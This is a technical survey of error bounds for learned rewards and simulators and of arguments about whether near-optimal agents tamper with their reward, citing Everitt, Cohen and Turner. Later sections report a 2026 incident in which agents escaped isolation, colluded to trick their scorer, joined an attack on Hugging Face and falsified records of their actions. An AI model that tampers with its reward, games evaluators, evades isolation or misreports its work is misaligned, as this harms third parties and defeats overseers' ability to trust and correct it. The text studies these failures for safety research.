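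A learned reward usually comes with an average error over some dataset, not a limit on the error that holds everywhere. Suppose normal operation of the reactor earns 0.9 per step under both rewards. Another valve setting makes the product unusable, so its intended reward is 0, but the learned reward gives it 1. If this setting occurs once in a million records and the learned reward is otherwise perfect, the average error is 0.000001. The optimal policy for the learned reward still uses the setting at every step and loses the entire intended return of 90.

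Let e(s,a) be the size of the reward error. Repeating the derivation with averages gives

average loss ≤ ε + (1/(1−γ)) × [average of e under π* + average of e under π]

where each average uses that policy's occupancy. Data that resemble good behaviour can keep the first average small. The second depends on the trained policy, which training selects for a high learned reward and therefore tends to steer towards states where r̂ is too high. In the reactor example, the first average is 0 and the second is 1, a million times the error on the data. Multiplying the data error by a coverage coefficient would account for this, but that coefficient is itself a million here.

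Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) state the general result in the title of their paper, *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions: Low Training Error Does Not Guarantee Low Regret*. Regret is another name for the return gap. According to *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), Fluri, Lang and colleagues divide regret by the difference between the best and worst possible returns, so it runs from 0 to 1. The reactor policy above has a normalised regret of 1 despite its tiny training error.

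A low enough average error prevents this failure if the data include every action in every state, because it then limits the error everywhere. In the example, an optimal policy can choose the unusable product only if its learned reward reaches 0.9, so an average error below 0.0000009 would rule this out. The required accuracy depends on how often the data include the rarest action that could do harm, and a test score averaged over the data doesn't identify that action.

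A better learning algorithm cannot remove the problem in general. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) considers a learner with a finite set of candidate reward functions, none of which is exactly right. If the closest candidate has average squared error ε and the coverage coefficient is C, then for every learner there is a true reward for which the loss is at least of order √(Cε), with a probability that does not shrink to zero. More data reduce a second term in the bound but leave this one unchanged. With ε = 0.0001 and C = 100, this term is 0.1, up to a constant factor.

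### Staying close to a reference policy

One response is to restrict how far training can move the policy from one whose behaviour the data cover. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, assume that the training reward and the intended reward have a known correlation ρ over the states and actions of a reference policy. Both rewards are scaled to have a standard deviation of 1 there. If the new policy raises the average training reward by g, the intended reward improves by at least

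ρg − √(1−ρ²) × √(χ² − g²)

Here χ² measures how much the two policies' occupancies differ. It is the average of (new occupancy/old occupancy − 1)² under the reference policy.

With ρ = 0.9, g = 1 and χ² = 2, the guaranteed improvement is 0.46. If the same gain requires a larger shift, with χ² = 10, the formula gives −0.41, so the new policy may be worse than the reference policy. The formula stops guaranteeing an improvement when χ² reaches about 5.3. The guarantee also requires the new policy to avoid every action that the reference policy never takes. As Liu and colleagues point out, the correlation doesn't constrain the intended reward for such actions, so it could be arbitrarily bad.

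Language-model training commonly uses a KL penalty for the same purpose. As in value iteration, the penalty weights each answer's original probability by exp(r̂/λ). Suppose all answers deserve the same reward, but the learned reward is too high by 1 for an answer with an original probability of one in a million. That answer's probability rises to about 2.2% with λ = 0.1 and to 99.8% with λ = 0.05.

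Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove more generally that the loss from using an imperfect reward grows as the reward error increases and as λ shrinks. They also show that, under certain assumptions, averaging n reward models makes the result approach the ideal one at a rate of 1/√n. Averaging can remove errors that vary from model to model, but not errors that all the models share.

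### A distance between reward functions

Developers often judge a learned reward by training a policy on it and watching how it behaves. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) shows how this can mislead. Suppose a user prefers state A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks A first, C second and B last. As long as the agent can reach A, it behaves perfectly. If A later becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the user's least preferred state.

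Gleave and colleagues therefore compare the reward functions directly. They first remove any difference due to potential shaping, then compute the correlation ρ between the two rewards over a chosen distribution D of transitions. Their distance, called EPIC, is √((1−ρ)/2), which is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards and 1 for opposite ones. If the number of states and actions is finite, a policy that is optimal for the learned reward loses at most

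16 × K × ‖r‖ × EPIC/(1−γ)

under the intended reward, where ‖r‖ measures the size of the intended reward. K is a coverage coefficient. At every time step, the probability of each transition under the optimal policy for either reward must be at most K times its probability under D.

With γ = 0.99, ‖r‖ = 1 and K = 1, its most favourable value, the bound falls below 100 only if the correlation exceeds 0.992. If D is uniform, K is at most the number of states squared times the number of actions, which is 200 for ten states and two actions. At that value, the correlation has to exceed 0.9999998. However, the theorem also applies to environments other than the training one, provided that K is finite there. It applies only to policies that are exactly optimal for the learned reward, so a near-optimal policy could still visit transitions that D barely covers.

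A large distance doesn't imply a large loss. If the agent's actions don't affect the distribution of the next state, and rewards depend only on the state, every policy has the same expected return.

*STARC* (2023) argues that the EPIC bound concerns the wrong kind of regret, because it does not compare the loss with the gap in value between the best and worst policies. For example, if the best policy earns 100 and the worst earns 99, a loss of 1 is only 1% of V_max but is the largest loss possible. *STARC* proves that the EPIC distance gives no general bound on the loss relative to this gap.

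### A wrong simulator

Errors in transition probabilities can be much more damaging than reward errors of similar size. Let e be the largest total difference between the real and simulated probabilities of the next states, over all states and actions. If the simulator puts half a percent of the probability on the wrong next state, e is 0.01. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, prove that an optimal policy for the simulator loses at most

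2γR_max e/(1−γ)²

in the real system, when rewards lie between −R_max and R_max.

The proof resembles the one for reward errors. At each step, errors in the transition probabilities can change the expected value of the next state by up to e times the largest value, R_max/(1−γ). Over the horizon, these errors add up to a difference of at most γR_max e/(1−γ)² between a policy's simulated and real returns. Comparing a policy with the optimal one uses this bound twice, once for each policy.

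Subtracting 1/2 from rewards between 0 and 1 gives R_max = 1/2 without changing the ranking of policies, so the bound becomes γe/(1−γ)². At γ = 0.99 and e = 0.01, the bound is 99, while the largest possible loss is 100. A reward error of 0.01 adds only 2 to the bound.

Even an informative bound would not show whether the new policy is better than the one already in use. In the earlier reactor example, the safe mode earns 0.9 per step and the fast mode earns 1. Suppose the fast mode has a 0.5% chance of destroying the reactor at each step, but the simulator models it as harmless. An operator who switches from the safe mode to the simulator's optimal policy expects the return to rise from 90 to 100, but it falls to 66.9. This is consistent with the bound, which allows a loss of up to 99.

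In a simulated grid problem based on customers' interactions with a website, Petrik and colleagues found that the model's optimal policy could be significantly worse than the existing one when they built the model from few samples.

In *Robust Policy Optimization with Baseline Guarantees*, Chow, Petrik and Ghavamzadeh (2018) subtract γR_max/(1−γ) times the model error e(s,a) from the reward of each action, so the computed return never exceeds the real one. The operator adopts the new policy only if this pessimistic return is higher than the known return of the existing policy.

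In the reactor, the penalty for the fast mode is 49.5 × 0.01 = 0.495 per step, so the operator keeps the safe mode. The fast mode becomes acceptable once its e is below about 0.002, which limits the chance of destruction to 0.1% per step, close to the true break-even point of 1 in 891. In other problems the penalty can be far too large, because it is calculated as if every modelling error involved the largest possible values.

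Petrik and colleagues give an example in which a cautious test rejects a clear improvement. An uncertain outcome later in the task affects both policies equally, so the new policy returns 11 or −9 and the existing one returns 10 or −10. The new policy is better by 1 either way, but a test that compares its worst case (−9) with the existing policy's best case (10) rejects it. They instead maximise the smallest improvement over the existing policy across all models consistent with the data. The existing policy always scores zero on this measure, so the chosen policy can't be worse. Finding the best policy in this sense is NP-hard, meaning no efficient general method is known, but their approximate algorithm reliably improved on the existing policy in the grid problem.

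This guarantee applies only if e bounds the model's error, and it covers only the average return from the usual starting states.

### Near-optimality as a definition of alignment

Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, use the return gap to define alignment. A policy is ε-value aligned with a person in a given environment if its return gap under that person's reward function is at most ε in every state. The transfer result above implies that if a learned reward is within η of the person's own, a policy within ε of optimal in every state under the learned reward is (ε + 2η/(1−γ))-value aligned with that person.

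The definition requires near-optimality in every state, so it covers rare states. But it still allows harms that occur late and random policies that eventually destroy the reactor.

Brown and colleagues note that a tester who can only ask what action the agent would take cannot verify exact alignment, and even approximate verification may need several queries in every state. To make a short test possible, they assume the agent is rational, meaning that it only takes actions that are exactly optimal for some reward function of its own. They also assume this function is a weighted sum of features the tester knows. The tester can then verify exact alignment by asking for the agent's reward weights, its rewards or values in selected states, or its preferences between trajectories.

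If a policy is rational, the tester can predict its behaviour in states that the test never covers, but a policy from approximate dynamic programming need not be rational in this sense. Suppose the bottling machine's controller trains on the operator's reward and learns run-and-wait. If the tester asks for the reward used in training, the answer is exactly right, yet the controller waits in the jam for ever. The test would show that the two reward functions agree, but not that the policy maximises them.

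### Measuring performance from a baseline

Marklund and colleagues object to measuring harm by distance from optimal. Suppose the best possible agent would achieve a return of 100 and the actual agent achieves 90. Deploying the actual agent is an improvement if the world without any agent is worth 80 but does harm if that world is worth 95, even though the return gap is 10 in both cases.

They propose two reference values instead. The baseline value is the expected return if nobody deploys the agent and people carry on as before. Performance below it is detrimental, but not necessarily catastrophic, since a robot that knocks over a vase also falls below the baseline. The orthogonal value supplies a scale. It is the expected return of a sequence of states that is unrelated to human preferences, and formally the one whose probability distribution has the shortest description as a computer program.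 Performance is catastrophic to degree k, from 0 to 1, if it is at most

baseline value − k × (baseline value − orthogonal value)

At k = 1, the agent has undone all the benefit that the baseline has over an arbitrary state of the world.

Marklund and colleagues illustrate this with a city that a person has spent a long time building in the computer game Minecraft. Replacing the city with a random arrangement of blocks would be a catastrophe, because the blocks would almost certainly form no usable buildings. The random blocks would still be better than the worst possible outcome, such as a city of giant spiders for a designer who fears them. Marklund and colleagues do not use the worst case as the reference because an agent with the wrong goal is more likely to destroy what people value than to pursue the exact opposite.

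#### The gridworld

Their numerical example is a grid of 48 by 48 cells that wraps around at the edges. One randomly placed cell is the most desirable and another is the least desirable, and the reward is highest near the first and lowest near the second. Past human activity has brought the starting state fairly close to the most desirable cell. Without an agent, human activity moves the state one cell closer to it with probability 0.8 at each step.

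With γ = 0.9, the baseline value is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from the quality of the starting state and 3.7 from the improvements that people would later make. The orthogonal value is 0 because the two special cells are equally likely to be anywhere, so a path chosen without knowing where they are gains as much from one as it loses from the other, on average. An agent with an expected return of 3.9 is therefore catastrophic to degree 0.5.

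#### What remains unsettled

The objection applies to a return gap reported alone. A bound on the gap can exclude harm when it is combined with the reference values. If the optimal value is 100, the baseline 80 and the orthogonal value 0, any gap below 20 guarantees an improvement over the baseline, and any gap below 20 + 0.5 × 80 = 60 excludes a catastrophe of degree 0.5. If the baseline is 95 instead, an improvement requires a gap below 5. The theorems in the earlier sections remain usable, but the largest acceptable gap depends on how good the world would be without the agent.

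The new definition also shares two weaknesses with the average return gap. First, it averages over everything the designer is uncertain about, including which policy training will produce. With the values above, a design that achieves 100 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise has an expected return of 90. That is above the baseline, so the design is not even slightly catastrophic under the definition, although one in ten of the agents it produces destroys everything of value. Second, the return is discounted, so late harms have little effect on it. If the reactor would otherwise run normally, with a baseline of 100 and an orthogonal value of 0, a controller that destroys it at step 459 is catastrophic only to degree 0.01.

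The orthogonal value depends on the programming language used to measure simplicity. In principle, someone could construct a language in which the best possible city has the shortest description. Marklund and colleagues regard such languages as pathological and expect all common ones to give similar results, but their argument for this is informal. They count 12 symbols for the uniform distribution over Minecraft states in Python, and consider it very unlikely that any program that short could describe a desirable city. They leave open whether there is a deeper reason. The definition also makes sense only if the baseline value exceeds the orthogonal value, which they expect in realistic cases but cannot guarantee.

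### Good behaviour from wrong rewards

The bounds in this section limit how bad a policy trained on a wrong reward can be, but such a policy may do far better than they guarantee. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Li, Misra and colleagues trained about 16,000 agents on fixed datasets, many of them with rewards deliberately set to zero, drawn at random or given the opposite sign to the true reward. In one task, a simulated one-legged robot must hop forward as fast as possible without falling. Policies trained on the wrong rewards often performed much better than the policy that collected the data, and occasionally better than policies trained on the true reward. They also stayed upright for longer, though none of the wrong rewards encouraged that.

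Both the algorithm and the data contribute to this result. Offline algorithms are usually pessimistic, which means they assign low values to actions that might lead outside the dataset. In the hopping data, an episode ends when the robot falls, so the long recordings are the ones where it stayed up. A policy that stays within the data for as long as possible therefore avoids falling, whatever the reward. Li and colleagues call this a survival instinct.

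The theorem has three main conditions. The data must include everything the optimal policy does, the algorithm must be pessimistic enough, and the data must have a positive bias. Positive bias means that any policy that stays within the data and does nearly as well as possible there under the wrong reward is also near-optimal under the true one. When these conditions hold, the learned policy has a return close to optimal under the true reward and a small chance of leaving the states in the data. If the data contain only safe states, the policy is therefore unlikely to reach an unsafe one.

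Pessimism would also prevent the mistake with the reactor's unusable product. One method that Li and colleagues use subtracts a penalty proportional to 1/√n from the reward for an action with n records. If the penalty is exactly 1/√n and the product appears once in a million records, its learned reward falls from 1 to 0, while that of normal operation falls only from 0.9 to 0.899. But once the data contain about 100 records of the product, the penalty is too small to outweigh the error, and the policy chooses the product again.

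The experiments show similar limits. In HalfCheetah, a task with a two-legged running robot, every recording lasts 1,000 steps, so length does not distinguish good recordings from bad ones. Policies trained there on wrong rewards mostly did no better than imitation of the data. Wrong rewards also did more harm when the data came from many different policies, because the learner could then stay within the data in many ways, some of them bad. Wide coverage, which tightens the bounds for a correct reward, can therefore make a learner more sensitive to errors in the reward.

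In a separate test on safety benchmarks, Li and colleagues deleted every transition that violated a safety constraint and ran ordinary offline algorithms on the rest. The resulting policies generally had few violations, except in one group of tasks where other methods also struggled. People who choose the data can therefore convey part of what they want without putting it in the reward. The bias can also work against them, and Li and colleagues warn that even the right reward may then fail to produce the right behaviour.

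## Whether a near-optimal policy must tamper with its reward

In the previous section the reward function could be wrong, but the policy could not change it. In a real system, a sensor, a program or a person produces each reward, and a capable policy may be able to interfere with them. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) calls such interference reward tampering and distinguishes it from exploiting a badly written reward function without altering it.

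In their grid-world example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The intended reward is the number of diamonds there minus the number of rocks. The agent instead receives an observed reward that multiplies each count by its own weight, and it can switch either weight between −1 and +1 by stepping on a tile. With one diamond and two rocks in the goal area, the intended reward is −1, but the observed reward is 3 if both weights are +1. The optimal policy for the observed reward sets both weights to +1 and pushes every rock and diamond into the goal area.

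If the weights are part of the state, the problem is an ordinary MDP. V* is then the best achievable observed return, including any gain from tampering.

### The argument and its inequality

The argument that a near-optimal policy will tamper has three premises:

1. Training yields a policy with a return gap of at most ε.
2. Interfering with the reward signal would raise the return by G, which is more than ε.
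3. The policy can reach a state where it could interfere.

The conclusion is that it will interfere. To see how far this follows, suppose the opportunity arises once, at step t, with probability p, and declining it forfeits G from that step on. If the policy declines with probability q on arrival, the performance difference lemma adds at least p × q × γ^t × G to its return gap. The total is at most ε, so

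q ≤ ε/(pγ^tG)

Suppose a controller earns 0.5 per step because its plant runs at half the rated output, and tampering with the output meter would raise the recorded reward to 1 at every later step. With γ = 0.99, the return is 50 without tampering and 100 with it, so G is 50. The table gives the limit on the chance that a policy with a return gap of 1 declines to tamper.

| Chance that the opportunity arises | At step 0 | At step 100 | At step 300 |
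|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 5.5% | 41% |
| 0.1 | 20% | 55% | no limit |
| 1 in a million | no limit | no limit | no limit |

The argument is therefore nearly valid if every episode begins with the opportunity. If the opportunity arises by chance once in a million episodes, always declining it adds only 0.00005 to the return gap, so a policy with a gap of 1 could still decline every time.

An opportunity to tamper can also be rare only because the policy never goes where it arises. If the controller could reach the meter within ten steps without losing reward, a policy that stays away loses 0.99¹⁰ × 50, or about 45. In the lemma, this loss comes from the decisions that keep the policy away from the meter. A policy with a return gap of 1 therefore has at most a 2.2% chance of never tampering, however rarely anyone has seen it near the meter.

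If the opportunity to tamper stays open, declining for one step and tampering at the next loses only 0.5, so a return gap of 1 doesn't limit the chance of declining at any single step. But a policy that never tampers still loses 50, and a deterministic policy with a return gap of 1 can wait at most two steps before tampering.

### Which return the gap measures

Whether ε is small depends on which reward is used to measure it. If tampering stops all useful production, it reduces the intended return from 50 to 0. By the same inequality, a gap of 1 under the intended reward then limits the chance of tampering at the first step to 2%. No policy can have a small gap under both rewards here, because the two gaps add up to at least 50. A tester therefore has evidence against tampering if a score computed outside the agent's reach is close to the best achievable.

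A return gap measured where tampering never came up does not show whether a policy would tamper. Two policies can behave identically throughout training even if one would tamper given the chance and the other would not. The theorems on approximate dynamic programming do not settle the question either, because the coverage coefficient for policies that tamper is infinite when the training data include no states in which the reward has been altered.

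The argument would be much stronger if the controller's value estimates were accurate. A controller that is greedy for an estimate within 25 of V* in every state must take a one-time opportunity worth 50. But a learner that has never seen the meter altered may value the altered state at 50 instead of 100, an error twice as large as that limit allows.

### How much tampering gains

The gain G can also be small. Everitt and colleagues note that an agent has no reason to alter a reward function that already gives the maximum in every state. The reactor in the earlier examples earned the maximum of 1 per step, so altering its reward would gain nothing if it was certain to stay intact. If it had an unavoidable 0.1% chance of failing at each step, its best return without tampering would be about 91, and securing the full reward by tampering would gain about 9.

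Everitt and colleagues also propose agents that gain nothing from tampering. One design evaluates each plan with the current reward function, even if the plan would change that function. In the grid world, the initial weights wrongly reward rocks, and a visit to the user corrects them. If an agent of this type expects to follow the corrected weights after a visit, it avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. A version that ignores this change in its later behaviour when planning neither avoids the user nor alters the weights, so it ends up collecting diamonds as intended.

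The result for the second version assumes that the reward function cannot directly affect the rest of the world and that rewards depend only on the state. Even then, the agent may gain by falsifying the information the reward function receives, which Everitt and colleagues treat as a separate problem. Michael Cohen objects in the essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* that their remedy requires a known environment, which nobody can specify for an agent acting in the real world.

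### The argument from an ambiguous signal

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) make the strongest version of the tampering argument in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*. They start from an idealised agent that has to learn its goal from observations, rather than from a measured return gap. If people send a large reward when something satisfies them, the agent may conclude that sending the reward was what satisfied them, and no observation can refute this conclusion.

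For the plant controller, past data fit two hypotheses equally well: that reward depends on output, and that it depends on the meter reading. Their predictions differ only if somebody interferes with the meter. Suppose the controller can test this by giving up one step's reward of 0.5. If reward depends on the meter reading, it earns 1 at every step afterwards, and otherwise it returns to normal operation. At γ = 0.99, the test raises the expected return if the controller assigns the meter hypothesis a probability above about 1%. At γ = 0.9, the threshold is 11%, because later rewards count for less. This is why Cohen and colleagues discuss short planning horizons as a possible remedy.

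The paper's conclusion depends on six assumptions. Cohen's essay estimates how likely each is to fail for at least a given share of very advanced agents, if their developers do not try to avoid it. He calls these estimates deliberately optimistic, meaning they overstate the chance of failure.

| Assumption | Chance that it fails | For at least this share of agents |
|---|---|---|
| The agent forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a human | 10% | 5% |
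| It weighs the costs and benefits of learning rationally | 40% | 40% |
| It has no strong initial bias against the hypothesis that the signal itself is the goal | 25% | 35% |
| Testing that hypothesis is possible and cheap | 30% | 30% |
| Whatever theory cannot rule out is probably possible, given enough available actions | 15% | 10% |
| The agent can beat weaker opponents if winning is possible | 5% | 1% |

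The last two assumptions concern whether the agent could take control of its reward despite human opposition, which Cohen argues would cause everyone to die. The first three take the place of the premise that the return gap is small. They require good decisions in a situation the agent has never met, while a small average gap establishes good decisions only in common situations. Cohen and colleagues are accordingly cautious in the published abstract, writing that, given "a few assumptions", the agent "may hypothesize" that the reward itself was the goal.

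Cohen accepts that the third assumption can fail. For example, an agent that has only ever seen chess boards may strongly favour the simple hypothesis that reward comes from winning at chess. He expects such cases to be less common among agents that have to model the real world to do useful work.

### Turner's reply

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that these arguments rest on a misunderstanding of what reward does in training. A policy-gradient method runs the policy and then makes the actions that led to high reward more likely in similar situations. Reward therefore strengthens whatever produced the rewarded behaviour, and this need not include any concern with reward. If a robot receives reward for putting rubbish in a bin, training strengthens its ability to recognise rubbish and carry it there. Training has never strengthened the separate behaviour of pressing the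 button that delivers the reward.

For example, suppose the plant controller can tamper once per episode, at the first step, and does so with probability one in a million. There is a 99% chance that it never tampers in 10,000 episodes, in which case training leaves this probability almost unchanged. If it does tamper, the return is 50 higher than expected. For a policy whose only parameter is the log-odds of tampering, an update with a step size of 0.1 then multiplies the odds by about 150. Three episodes with tampering would raise the probability from one in a million to more than 70%.

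Until that happens, the controller's return gap is 50, half of V_max. Turner thus rejects the premise that training yields a small return gap when tampering is possible. Developers may not notice the gap, because 50 is the best return they have ever seen. Theorems that guarantee convergence to V* generally assume that the learner keeps trying every action in every state, which Turner considers unrealistic for an agent acting in the world.

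He also rejects the argument that selecting for high reward must produce agents that pursue reward. If reward arrives exactly when rubbish reaches the bin, training selects just as strongly for putting rubbish in the bin. He points out that evolution similarly selected for reproductive success without producing animals that pursue it as such.

The essay *Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)* agrees with Turner but argues for the narrower claim that a policy from current reinforcement learning methods does not necessarily act to maximise the reward function. This is enough to refute the argument that such a policy must tamper with its reward, but it does not establish how often trained policies do.

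### Answers to Turner

One answer is that reward and task success already diverge during ordinary training. No practical reward signal is perfect, so a policy that does whatever the scorer rewards will sometimes earn more than one that simply does the task. Training can then favour the first policy without a one-in-a-million discovery, which means that p in the inequality is not small.

Cohen argues that some tasks cannot be done well without deliberately pursuing reward. He imagines an agent that has to play a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, the agent has to treat reward as evidence of what counts as success, work out what causes reward, and act on what it learns. Cohen expects an agent that has learned this strategy to consider it elsewhere too. He concedes that superhuman chess doesn't require this strategy, since an agent could simply try to win.

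The video games support a conclusion about agents with a small return gap across many unfamiliar environments, but they do not show that the strategy extends to altering the scorer. An agent might infer the rules of each new game from its score without ever considering changing the program that counts the points. If altering the scorer was impossible in every training game, this agent would get the same return in those games as one that would alter the scorer if it could.

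Turner also argued that an agent that understands its own training may avoid the reward button, because pressing it would change the agent's later behaviour and so frustrate its present goals. Critics replied that an agent that could predict this change could also predict the reward, and that a planner built to maximise predicted reward would press the button. The two sides disagree about whether the agent chooses by a learned sense of which outcomes are good, which may differ from the reward, or by adding up predicted rewards, which makes it follow the reward by design.

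Turner has since qualified his view for language models. In 2025 he wrote that he had not realised in 2022 that learning from human text may lead such a model to think about reward even before reinforcement learning begins. Reinforcement learning could then strengthen those thoughts along with the behaviour they lead to.

Training might also encourage tampering through milder forms of cheating. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, sort such behaviour by what the model exploits: superficial features such as length, reasoning that only looks valid, weaknesses of the judge, or the tests, logs and tools. They argue that apparently harmless shortcuts can teach a model to treat the evaluator as separate from the task. If so, the relevant p is the combined frequency of all the exploits that share a strategy. If a thousand exploits are each available in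 one episode in 100,000, about 1% of episodes offer one. With G = 50 for each and a return gap of 0.1, the policy can decline at most 20% of these opportunities on average, though it could still decline a particular exploit every time.

### Agents that target their scorer

The most detailed evidence comes from an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks with an automated scorer. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, studied the agents' messages and reasoning for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to communicate, and many of them worked together on tricking the scorer. About 700 joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, apparently mainly to learn how the scorer worked rather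 than to steal answers.

Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible because of a mistake in the benchmark. According to Mint's *When AI learns to cheat*, no model had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks. Honest work on an impossible task earns nothing, so a successful cheat gains the entire score. The incident therefore supports the premises that interference can gain a great deal and that present-day agents can reach states where they can attempt it.

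The agents' behaviour does not support the premise of a small return gap. Within hours, they had worked out how to generate answers that would have passed, but they held back because they wrongly believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. A policy that was near-optimal for the actual score would have submitted the answers. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing so that others could learn more about the scorer, which makes it hard to describe each agent as maximising its own score.

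The agents' behaviour fits parts of Cohen's argument better. They formed hypotheses about how the scorer worked and accepted losses to test them, as his first two assumptions predict. One of their main hypotheses was false, so they directed their efforts at an imagined version of the scorer.

Of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% quickly joined the attack. This apparently low chance of declining on arrival doesn't imply a small return gap. The inequality implies that a near-optimal policy rarely declines a large gain, but a policy far from optimal may rarely decline one too. The figure also doesn't give the share of all agents that would target their scorer, because OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and Wijk and colleagues analysed only those that used the board.

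According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the investigation, the agents' most common stated reason for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it or tamper with it. He adds that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. More than 7% of the transcripts contained falsified records of the agents' actions, but the falsified records the investigators found were small, obvious tests.

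#### What training had reinforced

OpenAI's findings fit Turner's account of how reward works. Mint reports that in an earlier training run, an agent that had to recreate a software library instead copied a hidden reference version, and received the reward because the answer was correct. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a training run in which agents increasingly learned to probe and exploit parts of their environment. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* calls reward hacking a common problem in training and evaluations, and adds that persistence is valuable but can amplify misalignment.

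If this explanation is right, training strengthened cheating because cheating had occurred and earned reward, and no agent needed to value reward for its own sake. Turner's mechanism is therefore reassuring only if tampering and similar behaviour do not occur during training, because it makes them more frequent once they earn reward.

The explanation is still tentative. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training. METR wants independent investigators to determine, among other things, which training runs led to such behaviour after incidents occur, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. An agent that targets its scorer because similar cheats once earned reward may behave like one that pursues reward in general, as long as the opportunities are familiar. To tell them apart, researchers would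 have to offer a way to tamper that is unlike anything rewarded in training.

The evidence about the agents' reasoning is also weakened by how it was analysed. The investigators had six days on site and more than a thousand very long transcripts, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to analyse them. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that the investigators noticed no cases of the model lying in its analysis but were not confident they would have detected it.

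## Guarantees that cover the dangerous states themselves

A small return gap restricts an action only if that action loses a lot of reward. To prevent a particular failure, such as the destruction of the reactor, designers can instead define that failure separately from the reward and bound its probability. Most methods need a list of failure states. They differ in what else they assume and in how much return they give up.

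### Penalties for failure

The simplest method subtracts a penalty K from the return when a failure occurs. Let F(π) be the discounted chance that policy π fails, with a failure at step t weighted by γ^t, and let J(π) be its ordinary return, which lies between 0 and V_max. The penalised return is J(π) − K × F(π).

Let σ be the safest policy, meaning the one with the smallest F. If π is within ε of optimal for the penalised return, it is at most ε worse than σ:

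J(π) − K × F(π) ≥ J(σ) − K × F(σ) − ε

Since J(π) exceeds J(σ) by at most V_max, rearranging gives

F(π) − F(σ) ≤ (V_max + ε)/K

For the reactor, with V_max = 100 and ε = 1, a penalty of 10,000 limits the extra discounted chance of destruction to 1.01%. If the safest policy never fails, the undiscounted chance of destruction by step 100 is at most 1.01%/0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 2.8%.

The limit includes the term V_max because a policy may take risks to earn more reward. The term drops out when the safest policy also has the highest ordinary return, which leaves a limit of ε/K, or 0.01%. This is the case if the destructive valve setting is the only danger.

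No finite penalty rules out all risk. In the earlier example, with a safe mode that earns 0.9 per step and a fast mode that earns 1, the fast mode was optimal if its chance of destroying the reactor was below 1 in 891 per step. A penalty of 10,000 for destroying the reactor only lowers that threshold to about 1 in 100,000.

A larger penalty also makes the problem harder to solve accurately. Returns now range from −K to V_max, and the errors of a fitted value function tend to grow with the range of values it represents. The table compares a fixed return gap of 1 with a learner whose worst-case value error is 0.01% of that range. For this learner, the return gap is set to the classical bound, which is 2γ/(1−γ) times the value error.

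| Penalty K | Limit on extra failure if ε = 1 | Return gap if value error is 0.01% of the range | Resulting limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10.1% | 22 | 12.2% |
| 10,000 | 1.0% | 200 | 3.0% |
| 100,000 | 0.10% | 1,982 | 2.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 19,802 | 2.0% |

In the last column, the limit never falls below 1.98%, however large the penalty. A value error of this size can allow an extra risk of about 0.02% per step, or about 2% over an effective horizon of 100 steps. Keeping ε at 1 while K rises from 0 to 10,000 requires a relative error 101 times smaller. Fitted Q-iteration would then need about 10,000 times as much data, because its sample requirement grows with the inverse square of the relative error.

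### How large the penalty must be

Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, calculate a sufficient penalty for deterministic systems. Some states are not failures themselves but lead to one whatever the controller does, such as when a car is too close to a pedestrian to stop. The paper's analysis is based on the assumption that failure follows within H steps of entering such a state. After a failure, the system remains in a failed state and receives a penalty of C at every step.

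With rewards between 0 and 1, an unsafe action can earn at most 1 per step for H steps and then −C for ever. A safe action allows the controller to avoid failure permanently and so earn at least 0. The safe action is therefore better whenever

C > 1/γ^H − 1

At γ = 0.99, this is 0.11 for a delay of 10 steps, 1.7 for 100 steps and about 23,000 for 1,000 steps. The required penalty grows exponentially with the delay H because discounting multiplies the penalty for a failure H steps later by γ^H.

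The formula covers the worst case, in which the unsafe action earns the full reward until the failure and the safe one earns nothing. In the earlier maintenance example, the reactor fails after 459 steps and the formula requires a penalty of 99.8 per step. But skipping maintenance raises the return by only 0.008, so a penalty of 0.01 per step would be enough.

When failures follow quickly, a moderate penalty also leaves room for large value errors. With H = 10 and C = 1, every unsafe action has an action gap of at least 80.9. A greedy policy therefore never takes an unsafe action if its value function is within 40 of V* in every state, safe or unsafe. An error of 40 is large, since the values range only from −100 to 100. However, it is difficult to ensure this accuracy in every state, including those the data rarely cover.

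Thomas and colleagues extend the result to an imperfect model that predicts a set of possible next states. If the set always contains the true next state, a planner can calculate pessimistic values from the worst state in each set. When some action's pessimistic value is at least 0, the greedy action is safe. Far from the data, the sets may have to be so large that no action meets this condition.

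The practical algorithm averages over several learned models because taking the worst case was too conservative and hindered exploration. It therefore lacks the theorem's guarantee, but in simulated robot tasks it still achieved competitive returns with far fewer failures than several model-free methods.

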